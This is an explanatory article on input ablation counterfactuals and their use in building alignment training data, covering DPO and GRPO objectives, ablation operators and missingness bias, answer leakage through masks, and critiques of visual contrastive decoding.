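# Input ablation counterfactuals in alignment training data

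## What an input ablation counterfactual is, and how it becomes training data

An input ablation counterfactual is a comparison between two runs of the same model. In one run, the model receives its full input. In the other, a researcher has removed or corrupted only one part of that input, such as an image, a passage or a hint. The difference between the outputs indicates how much the model's behavior depended on that part. Researchers use these comparisons to test models and to make training data for them.

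Suppose a user shows a photograph of a car to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, and asks how many wheels the car has. The model answers "four", and it gives the same answer when the user replaces the photograph with a blank image. Almost every car has four wheels, so the answer is usually right, and accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether the model used the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows the usual count, and the other is an edited copy that shows a different count, such as a car with six wheels. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of the models' errors on edited images, the model gave the usual count.

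Models can also answer many image questions without the image. When *HumanVQA* (2026) withheld the pictures from 960 visual questions, GPT-6-Luna's accuracy dropped from 88.4% to 54.3%, though some of those correct answers were guesses, since the questions came with answer options. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the text alone. How often the prior is correct depends on the questions. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without them.

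### The contrast

Write $s$ for the part of the input under study, $c$ for the rest, and $r(s)$ for whatever replaces $s$. For a response $y$, the contrast is

$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid c, s) - \log p(y \mid c, r(s)).$$

A positive contrast means the intact part makes the response more likely, and zero means it makes no difference. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that a model produces one at a time. The contrast is therefore also a sum over tokens, and in a long response a few of them, such as a number or a color, may account for nearly all of it.

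Here are some invented probabilities for the photograph of a six-wheeled car, using natural logarithms:

| Answer | Probability with the photograph | Probability with a blank image | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "four" | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| "six" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.71 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.14 | −1.03 |

The model still wrongly answers "four", even though the photograph made "six" fifteen times as likely. The contrast measures how much the photograph influences an answer, not whether the answer is correct or whether the model would give it.

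With an ordinary car, the photograph might raise the probability of "four" from 0.85 to 0.95. The contrast would then be only 0.11, and it could not exceed 0.16 even if the model became certain. A model that counted the wheels and a model that guessed would have similar contrasts on this question. The contrast is informative mainly when the answer is not already predictable from the language prior.

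The choice of $s$ matters as well. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names in their questions with generic words ("parrot" became "animal") and found almost no change in accuracy. They concluded that the bias comes from recognizing the object in the picture, not from reading its name. So a model may depend on the image to recognize a car and still not count the wheels. Ablating the whole image would measure that recognition as use of the image, whereas ablating only the wheels would not. When the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the edited images rose by 4.3 points.

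### Three uses of the ablated run

The simplest use is to generate worse responses that training then makes less likely. Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, had a small language model summarize news articles with and without an instruction to censor names and locations. Butcher used the summary written with the instruction as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. Both were paired with the prompt that lacked the instruction, so that training would change the model's default behavior. After training on 1,000 examples, the model mentioned 0.20 named entities per summary, compared with 4.37 for the original model and 1.25 for the original model with the instruction in its prompt.

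The ablated response is not always worse, so it needs to be checked. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 image questions without receiving the image. Automatically rejecting such answers would train a model to avoid correct answers.

If the removed part is misleading, the ablated run gives a cleaner response, and training can imitate it. Chua and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, bias-augmented consistency training, to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated view. The model first answers a clean prompt. Training then teaches it to give that same answer $y$ when the prompt also contains biasing text. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

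$$\mathcal{L}_{BCT} = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over the prompts with biasing text and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. No one has to write the target answers, and the model can produce fresh ones at any time, an advantage that *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) emphasizes. The price is that a mistake on the clean prompt becomes a target too.

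The ablated run can also be used only to score how much an output depends on the ablated input. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite sentences from a long document in support of its statements. To score a citation, they deleted the cited sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. This is the contrast above, with the cited sentences as $s$ and nothing in their place. They added a test of whether the cited sentences suffice on their own, and used the combined score to choose among up to ten candidate citations per statement.

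### Direct preference optimization

Many of the methods that use ablated responses train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its data are preference pairs: for an input $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. DPO gives every response an implicit reward,

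$$h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)},$$

and the loss depends on the difference between the two rewards in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. A response's implicit reward grows as the response becomes more likely relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the largest weight in each update. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided that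 the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that minimizes this loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{DPO}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the model produces the chosen responses from the full input and the rejected ones from the ablated input, the logarithm of the ratio in brackets is $\Delta(y)$. DPO then multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. With the invented numbers above, $\beta = 1$, and the model with the photograph as the reference, "six" rises from 0.15 to about 0.74 and "four" falls from 0.80 to about 0.25, so the photograph's initially weak influence now determines the model's most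 likely answer.

If a model ignores the photograph entirely, it produces the same distribution with and without it, so the contrast is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the pairs. The chosen response then has to come from another source, such as a person. The ratio also includes every other effect of the ablation. If a blank image leads the model to remark that it cannot see a picture, DPO makes that remark less likely, even though it was the honest response to a blank image.

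### Group relative policy optimization

A dependence score fits more naturally into reinforcement learning, where training raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, to the same question and gives each a reward $R_i$. It then computes an advantage for each rollout:

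$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the rollout's reward was above the group average and less likely if it was below. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The group average replaces the second network that earlier methods trained to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question.

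With four rollouts and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. A dependence bonus therefore changes the advantages only if it differs between rollouts for the same question.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If every rollout is correct and the rewards differ only by a tiny, noisy dependence bonus, normalization scales those differences up to full size, and the noise becomes the whole training signal for that question. *OR Else* (2026) reports, from the work on a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, that standard GRPO also has a bias that can favor longer responses. A model's responses may therefore grow longer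 under an ablation reward for reasons unrelated to the ablation.

### Conditions for isolation

A contrast isolates a behavior when its two sides differ only in the dependence that training is meant to change. This requires three conditions.

An input ablation must change only the target part of the input. The image pairs in *CounterCount* come close, because the edit changes the number of wheels or ears but keeps the viewpoint, lighting and background. People checked every pair by hand. Deleting a paragraph is cruder because it also shortens the prompt and may leave a later "this" or "she" without a referent.

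Whatever replaces the removed input must add no information. A black patch or a gap in a sentence is a removal trace, which a model can detect and use. The "without the image" condition can also vary between models. *HumanVQA* gave some models only the text, and gave a uniform gray image to models that cannot run without one.

The model must not be able to lower the loss through an easier solution than the intended one. In Chuang and colleagues' work on citations, the best-scoring candidates were slightly longer on average, so a model could have learned to cite more sentences instead of better ones. The researchers removed this shortcut by padding the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Even a clean edit of the input does not rule out shortcuts, because they also depend on the responses and the loss. In DPO on image questions, for example, a model can lower the loss by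 using the wording of the two responses and ignoring the image.

### Why irrelevant differences matter

A preference label shows which response is better but not why. If the chosen response is more accurate, but also longer and more cheerful, accuracy, length and cheerfulness explain the label equally well. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues call this underspecification in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. To address this, their method, CLAIR, uses a response from the model in training as the rejected one and has a stronger model revise it as little as possible to produce the chosen one. In one example, the revision keeps the outline of an answer and corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three.

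For comparison, they built a dataset called Stronger Preferred, in which the stronger model wrote the chosen response from scratch. The chosen responses in both datasets come from GPT-4 Turbo, but the two responses in a CLAIR pair share more words (a token overlap of 43%, against 24% for Stronger Preferred). In a third dataset, both responses came from the model being trained, and GPT-4 Turbo judged which was better. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, using 32,000 prompts each time. The table gives the change at the best checkpoint, in points, on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, their variant of DPO, explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

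| Training data | DPO | APO-zero | Imitating the chosen responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.95 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |
| Two responses and a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |

The most informative result is in the Stronger Preferred row, where imitating GPT-4 Turbo's responses helped the model but contrasting them with the model's own responses made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between the two responses, relevant or not. The evidence that minimal revision helps is less consistent than the evidence for this harm, because CLAIR's large gain appeared only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, the judged pairs did better than CLAIR's on this version of the benchmark.

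*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) found similar harm when the chosen response always came from one model and the rejected response always from a weaker one. Differences in style between the two, such as more emojis in the chosen responses, appeared in the trained model's output. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% to 10.3% with these pairs, but rose to 22.8% with pairs sampled from the model itself. This is encouraging for ablation, which can draw both responses from the same model, but an ablation may still change the length or confidence of a response.

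Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the contrast itself matters. Pan and colleagues argue that contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because it tends to come with higher-quality chosen responses. In their experiments, improving the chosen responses reliably improved the model, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. If that holds generally, an ablated response used only as the rejected response may add less than its designers expect.

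In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested directly how much the correctness of the chosen and rejected answers matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of mathematical solutions, in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Its math score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Correctness made some difference, but most of the gain must have come from something else in the pairs, which the researchers take to be the quality of the reasoning. Similarly, a model trained on ablation pairs may improve on a benchmark without relying any more on the removed image or passage.

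## Ways of removing part of an input, and the traces they leave

A researcher can delete a word from a sentence, but most image models need a complete rectangle of pixels, so something has to fill the hole. The replacement $r(s)$ is therefore part of the experiment, and it can change the model's output by itself. These are the common ways of removing something:

| Operator | What goes | What stays | What it adds |
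|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting text | The words and the space they took up | The remaining words, closed up | A shorter input, and sometimes broken grammar |
| Mask token | The words | Their place and, with one mask per token, their number | A special symbol that the model may rarely have met |
| Zeroed attention | The model's access to chosen tokens | The other tokens, with their original positions | No new symbol, but a gap in the positions |
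| Black or noisy image | The whole picture | The fact that there is an image | A picture of blackness or noise |
| Patch mask | One region | The surroundings, and the region's shape and place | Flat color and sharp edges |
| Crop | Everything outside a frame | The framed region | A new composition, and a new scale after resizing |
| Averaged features | What distinguishes this input from others | What the averaged inputs have in common | A mixture that may match no real input |
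| Inpainting | The original content of a region | The surroundings | Invented content that fits them |
| Fluent rewriting | A chosen fact or quality | Most of the passage | New wording, and possibly new facts |

Features here are the numbers a model uses to represent an input internally. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use attention to pass information between tokens.

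The area an operator covers is a poor guide to how much information it removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs and trained new classifiers on what remained. Accuracy was still 61.95% when they erased scattered pixels, but only 5.33% when they erased a single rectangle. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so a scattered tenth of a picture preserves most of it. Blurring also leaves some information behind. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what an image showed after blurring all of it.

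### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

An ablation may change a model's output because it removes information the model needed, or because it produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers first studied the second possibility, called the out-of-distribution problem, in feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. A common test of these scores is to remove the highest-scoring parts and measure how far accuracy falls.

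Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this test can be badly misleading. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs scored 76.68% on those but 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on altered photographs scored 63.53% on them. Both classifiers had the same pixels to work with, so most of the first one's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

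ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model on ablated data before measuring the loss of accuracy. The new model may rely on different features from the original, and accuracy may hold steady because another part of the input repeats the removed information. ROAR can thus show what information remains in a dataset, but it does not directly show how one existing model uses that information, as an ablation counterfactual is meant to.

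Jain and colleagues studied which wrong answers the replacement produces. They blacked out square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the mask itself was adding evidence. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's changed predictions had little to do with the original picture, even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

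They called this effect missingness bias and found it was similar when they filled the patches with the average color or random colors. Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they turn each patch into a token, so a researcher can drop a region's tokens without filling in anything. When tokens were dropped, the transformer usually kept its prediction or chose a related class. Blacking out the same patches biased the transformer more than dropping them did, but less than it biased ResNet-50.

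The bias can also change which parts of an image seem to matter. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, an attribution method that switches regions on and off, with eight fill colors. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under different colors agreed barely more than random selections would. A training method that used such scores to locate the evidence in an image would also depend on the fill color.

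*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) finds the same problem in medical models. A vision transformer's prediction shifted towards "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of a brain scan, even though the tumor remained visible. The paper measures this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class with and without random ablation. It reduces the bias with a linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on ablated inputs match those on clean ones. This often worked as well as retraining the whole model, with far less computation. But the correction treats any change in the prediction as an error, so when ablation removes real evidence, it could hide part of the effect a researcher wants to measure.

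### Why familiarity depends on the model

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that replacing features causes a given trained model's output to change. But they object that if the model never saw a mask token in training, its response to one depends largely on its random initialization and other settings, not on anything it learned about the task. They call explanations based on such responses "socially misaligned" because people expect an explanation to show what the model learned. The same objection applies to training data, because a rejected response to a strange input may reflect the model's random initialization instead of a habit worth correcting.

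Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words each time and measured the loss of accuracy, taking a smaller loss as a sign of a more familiar input. Replacing the words with mask tokens and setting the attention to them to zero lost the least accuracy. Deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method, and replacing their embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. The fifth method averaged the classifier's predictions over plausible replacement words from a language model and was regularly more than 10 points worse. Those replacements were presumably more natural than a row of mask tokens, but they could also change the sentence's meaning, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from a misleading one.

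Mask tokens do not have the same advantage in models that write text from left to right. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, whereas most chatbots were trained to predict the next word. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small next-word predictor. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in film-review sentences, choosing those that an attribution method ranked as most important. An altered sentence counted as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered sentences that were out of distribution when the attribution method ranked words by the size of their gradients.

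| Replacement | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Gemma tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Zeroed attention | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6 | 97.5 |
| Fluent edits by three language models | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.4 to 8.3 |

Deletion looks fairly safe here, but its rate rose to 81.4% when a different attribution method chose the words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the fine-tuned model's near-zero rates to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text, so the sentences may be just as odd despite the low rates. Alignment training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, for which the choice of operator matters much more.

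One response is to make ablated inputs familiar to the model by training on them. Hase and colleagues added an ablated copy of every example to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the operators. The method is better suited to studying explanations than to alignment, because it trains the model to give the original answer even after most of the evidence has been removed. Training a model to stop guessing would require a different target for those inputs.

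### When the trace reveals the answer

A familiar replacement can still carry information about the input, because a model that has seen thousands of black patches can learn what their shapes and positions mean. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used attribution methods to choose which pixels to mask, then trained a classifier on the masks alone. The masks followed the objects closely enough that the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

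Their analysis separates the sources of information. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after replacement, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the remaining pixels' contribution, and the second is the mask's. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if a model can work out the mask from the altered image. A fixed fill color makes this easy, and Rong and colleagues trained a small network that picked out the filled pixels almost perfectly. For example, if a model has to determine whether a dog is on the left or right of a photograph, and a researcher hides the dog with a black patch, the patch's position gives the answer.

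Masked text can leak answers through grammar. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) aims to score written rationales by how much they help a model predict the right answer. Some rationales simply state the answer, which makes them look more useful than they are. In pilot experiments, the researchers masked the words that gave the answer away, but found that models could exploit the masks. English attaches negation to an auxiliary verb, which also carries the tense. In the invented sentence "Last year the company [mask] sell cars", the hidden word is probably "didn't", because an ordinary positive statement would have "sold", so a model can infer the negation from the verb form.

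Training on masked and unmasked rationales together does not remove the problem. Jiang and colleagues construct an example in which a model copies the leaked answer when it is visible and reasons from the facts when the answer is masked. This model is optimal on both kinds of data, so the loss does not penalize the copying.

RORA replaces the masks with natural wording. A small model first identifies the words that leak the answer, and a second model rewrites them once for each possible answer, so the leaking phrase no longer matches the correct label. The researchers then train their evaluator to predict equally well across all versions. They tested RORA on yes-or-no questions by taking human-written facts and adding a sentence that stated the answer. The added sentence raised the score from 0.121 to 0.673 without RORA's corrections, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 with them.

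### Choosing the replacement that does least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of the input. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

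$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $\mathcal{M}_A(X, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average $\mathcal{L}$ than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because their average $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted average of the values for individual constants.

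Li and Janson tested this mainly on internal parts of models, though their definition also covers the embedding of an input token. In one experiment, the language model GPT-2-small had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as inserting the component's average value, 17.7% as much as inserting a value from another random input, and 11.1% as much as inserting zero. By this measure, the replacement value accounted for about two thirds of the component's apparent importance when the average was inserted, and almost nine tenths when zero was inserted.

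The best constant may encode the task's usual answer, because the search fits it to the task, even though it contains nothing about the particular input. If most photographs in a dataset show cars with four wheels, the best substitute for a photograph may represent an ordinary car. The ablated run would then show what the model answers for a typical image, which is a useful baseline but may differ from what it answers with no image. The search would also need repeating as training changes the model.

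### Natural replacements and their new content

A more natural replacement is harder to detect, but it adds content of its own. Rong and colleagues used a modest version, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors and a little random noise. This made the filled pixels much harder to find and retraining largely unnecessary for ranking attribution methods. In tests that removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84.

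Generative inpainting can produce a more realistic image, but Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods can introduce artifacts of their own. An inpainting model fills a gap with what usually appears in similar pictures, so if a researcher masks one wheel of an ordinary car, the model may paint the wheel back in. The edited photograph then looks realistic but still contains a wheel, and comparing the vision-language model's outputs on the two photographs would wrongly suggest that it ignores wheels.

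Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fluent edits can replace evidence with contrary evidence instead of just removing it. Their editing models receive a sentence with its important words masked, together with the label the new sentence should have, so a positive review can become a negative one. The probability of the original answer may then fall much further than it would if the evidence were absent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also note that an editor might change a prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

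Asking for a smaller edit reduces these side effects but doesn't eliminate them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training data for reward models, which score responses. To create the data, a language model worsens one quality of an answer and tries to leave the others alone. The paper calls true counterfactuals of this kind intractable and treats the rewrites as approximations. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was supposed to change, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measures the effect of the typos.

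Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure how much a reward model favors positive sentiment, they rewrite a positive response as a negative one, then rewrite that as a positive one. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so typos have been corrected in both. Such side effects of rewriting cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward is added to the effect of sentiment.

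The same idea could help with patches. Suppose the probability of "six" is 0.60 with the full photograph of the six-wheeled car, 0.06 with a black patch over the wheels, and 0.20 with an equally large patch over the background. The ordinary contrast is $\ln(0.60/0.06) = 2.30$. Comparing the two patched images gives $\ln(0.20/0.06) = 1.20$, so in this invented example almost half of the original contrast came from adding any patch. Both patched images contain the trace, but its position differs, and a model could learn to use that difference.

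## Visual contrastive decoding and what its contrast measures

Visual contrastive decoding can change a vision-language model's answers without any training. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The method runs the model on an intact image and a damaged copy, then raises the scores of tokens that depend on the intact one. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture. Later studies disagree with them about what the contrast measures, and the answer matters to anyone who builds training data from it.

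### How the method works

The method starts by making a damaged copy $v'$ of the image $v$. It borrows the noise process of diffusion models, a kind of image generator. Each of several hundred small steps slightly shrinks the pixel values and adds a little random noise. The method then repeats these steps for every token of the answer:

1. Run the model on $v$ and on $v'$, with the same question $x$ and the same text so far.
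2. Scale up the clean-image logits and subtract the scaled noisy-image logits.
3. Discard every token whose clean-image probability is below a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the most likely token's.
4. Sample the next token from what remains.

With $\ell$ for the logits, the formula is

$$p_{VCD}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v', x)\big],$$

restricted to tokens with $p(y \mid v, x) \ge \tau \max_w p(w \mid v, x)$. The strength $\alpha$ is zero for ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

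Suppose a photograph shows a black banana and a user asks what color it is. These probabilities are invented:

| Token | Clean image | Noisy image | Combined score | Result without the cutoff | Result with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.55 | 0.90 | −1.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "black" | 0.44 | 0.0999 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| "shoe" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0 |

The combined score doubles a token's log-probability given the clean image, then subtracts its log-probability given the noisy image. Log-probabilities can replace logits here because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The subtraction makes "black" the most likely answer, but it gives the nonsensical "shoe" a 31% chance, because that token is a hundred times more likely with the clean image than with the noisy one. The cutoff removes "shoe" because its clean-image probability, 0.01, is less than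 a tenth of the highest clean-image probability, 0.55.

Leng and colleagues tested the method on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Half the questions name an object that is there. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 83.29% to 87.73%. When the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside the visible objects, it rose from 78.96% to 80.88%. The two other models in the study also improved.

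### Variants with no image or a disturbed instruction

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, remove the image entirely. They observed that the image has less influence on each token as a caption gets longer, while hallucinated objects become more common. Their method, M3ID, therefore strengthens the contrast as the text grows:

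$$\hat{\ell}_t = \ell_c + (e^{\lambda t} - 1)(\ell_c - \ell_u).$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_u$ are the logits with and without the image, and $t$ is the token's position. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the contrast has a weight of 0.22 at the 10th token, 1.72 at the 50th and 6.39 at the 100th. The method skips the correction when the model is confident about the next token.

M3ID reduced the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object from 17.5% to 13.8% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image. But at a stronger setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of real objects mentioned fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. Favero and colleagues explain this with a picture of a man walking a dog on a leash. The word "leash" already makes a man likely, so the image adds little to the probability of mentioning him, and the model may leave him out.

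*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image and alters the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is "a confused objects detector". Two other variants degrade the image inside the model by keeping only some of its tokens. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps the tokens that receive the least attention, and attentional vision calibration (AvisC) keeps those that receive unusually high attention, which it treats as uninformative. Context-aware decoding applies a similar subtraction to text passages.

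### Does noise bring out the language prior?

Visual contrastive decoding is based on the assumption that a model given a noisy image falls back on its language prior, so subtracting its output for the noisy image removes the prior's influence. Leng and colleagues found some evidence that models do fall back on the prior. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the model began to favor "yellow" and "green". With distorted photographs, models also hallucinated more objects that are common in the training data or that often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

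Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found a different effect and concluded that noise made LLaVA-1.5 overlook objects instead of inventing them. They asked the model how many uncut fruits were in a picture, and it answered four. With 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise added to the picture, it answered three, two and zero. A language prior would presumably suggest an ordinary number of fruits, not a count that falls to zero as the noise grows.

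However, they contradict themselves about this case, first calling the original answer of four a hallucination and then saying that visual contrastive decoding "correctly" answers four. The example therefore shows how noise affects the model's perception, but not whether the decoding method corrected anything.

The POPE results support the same interpretation on a larger scale. When Yin and colleagues looked at the model's answers to the noisy images alone, 28.2% were "Yes", down from 39.2% with clean images, on questions about photographs from COCO, a standard labeled collection. If noise brought out hallucinated objects, that share should have risen. "No" is also a sensible answer, since a picture of noise doesn't contain a chair.

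The two findings may both be right, because they concern different questions. A question about a banana's color presupposes that there is a banana, and the model's prior can supply a color when the picture doesn't. When asked whether a banana is present, the model can treat the noise as evidence of absence. In that case the noise is a removal trace, and the contrast measures how the model's output differs between an image of an object and static.

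### Why the benchmark scores rose

Subtracting a run that leans towards "No" pushes the final answer towards "Yes". LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of the COCO questions with random absent objects, when the correct share was 50%, so almost any push towards "Yes" would have helped. Yin and colleagues tested this with two deliberately crude alternatives. One added a request to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In the last two columns, the absent objects often appear with the visible ones in other images.

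| Method | Accuracy, random objects | "Yes" answers | Accuracy, associated objects | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Request for "Yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

Changing the answer to "Yes" in close cases did better than contrastive decoding in both settings, though it doesn't increase the model's use of the image.

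Leng and colleagues' results show the same pattern. In their appendix, contrastive decoding, which is meant to reduce hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy under greedy decoding from 87.10% to 88.49%. Half of the questions concern absent objects, so the two error rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. The share of present objects that the model missed fell from 23.7% to 15.4%, but the share of absent objects that it hallucinated, by wrongly answering "Yes", more than tripled, from 2.1% to 7.6%.

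The plausibility cutoff also raises scores when the baseline is random sampling. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling returns the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. Even without any contrast, the cutoff removes "Yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers this question correctly.

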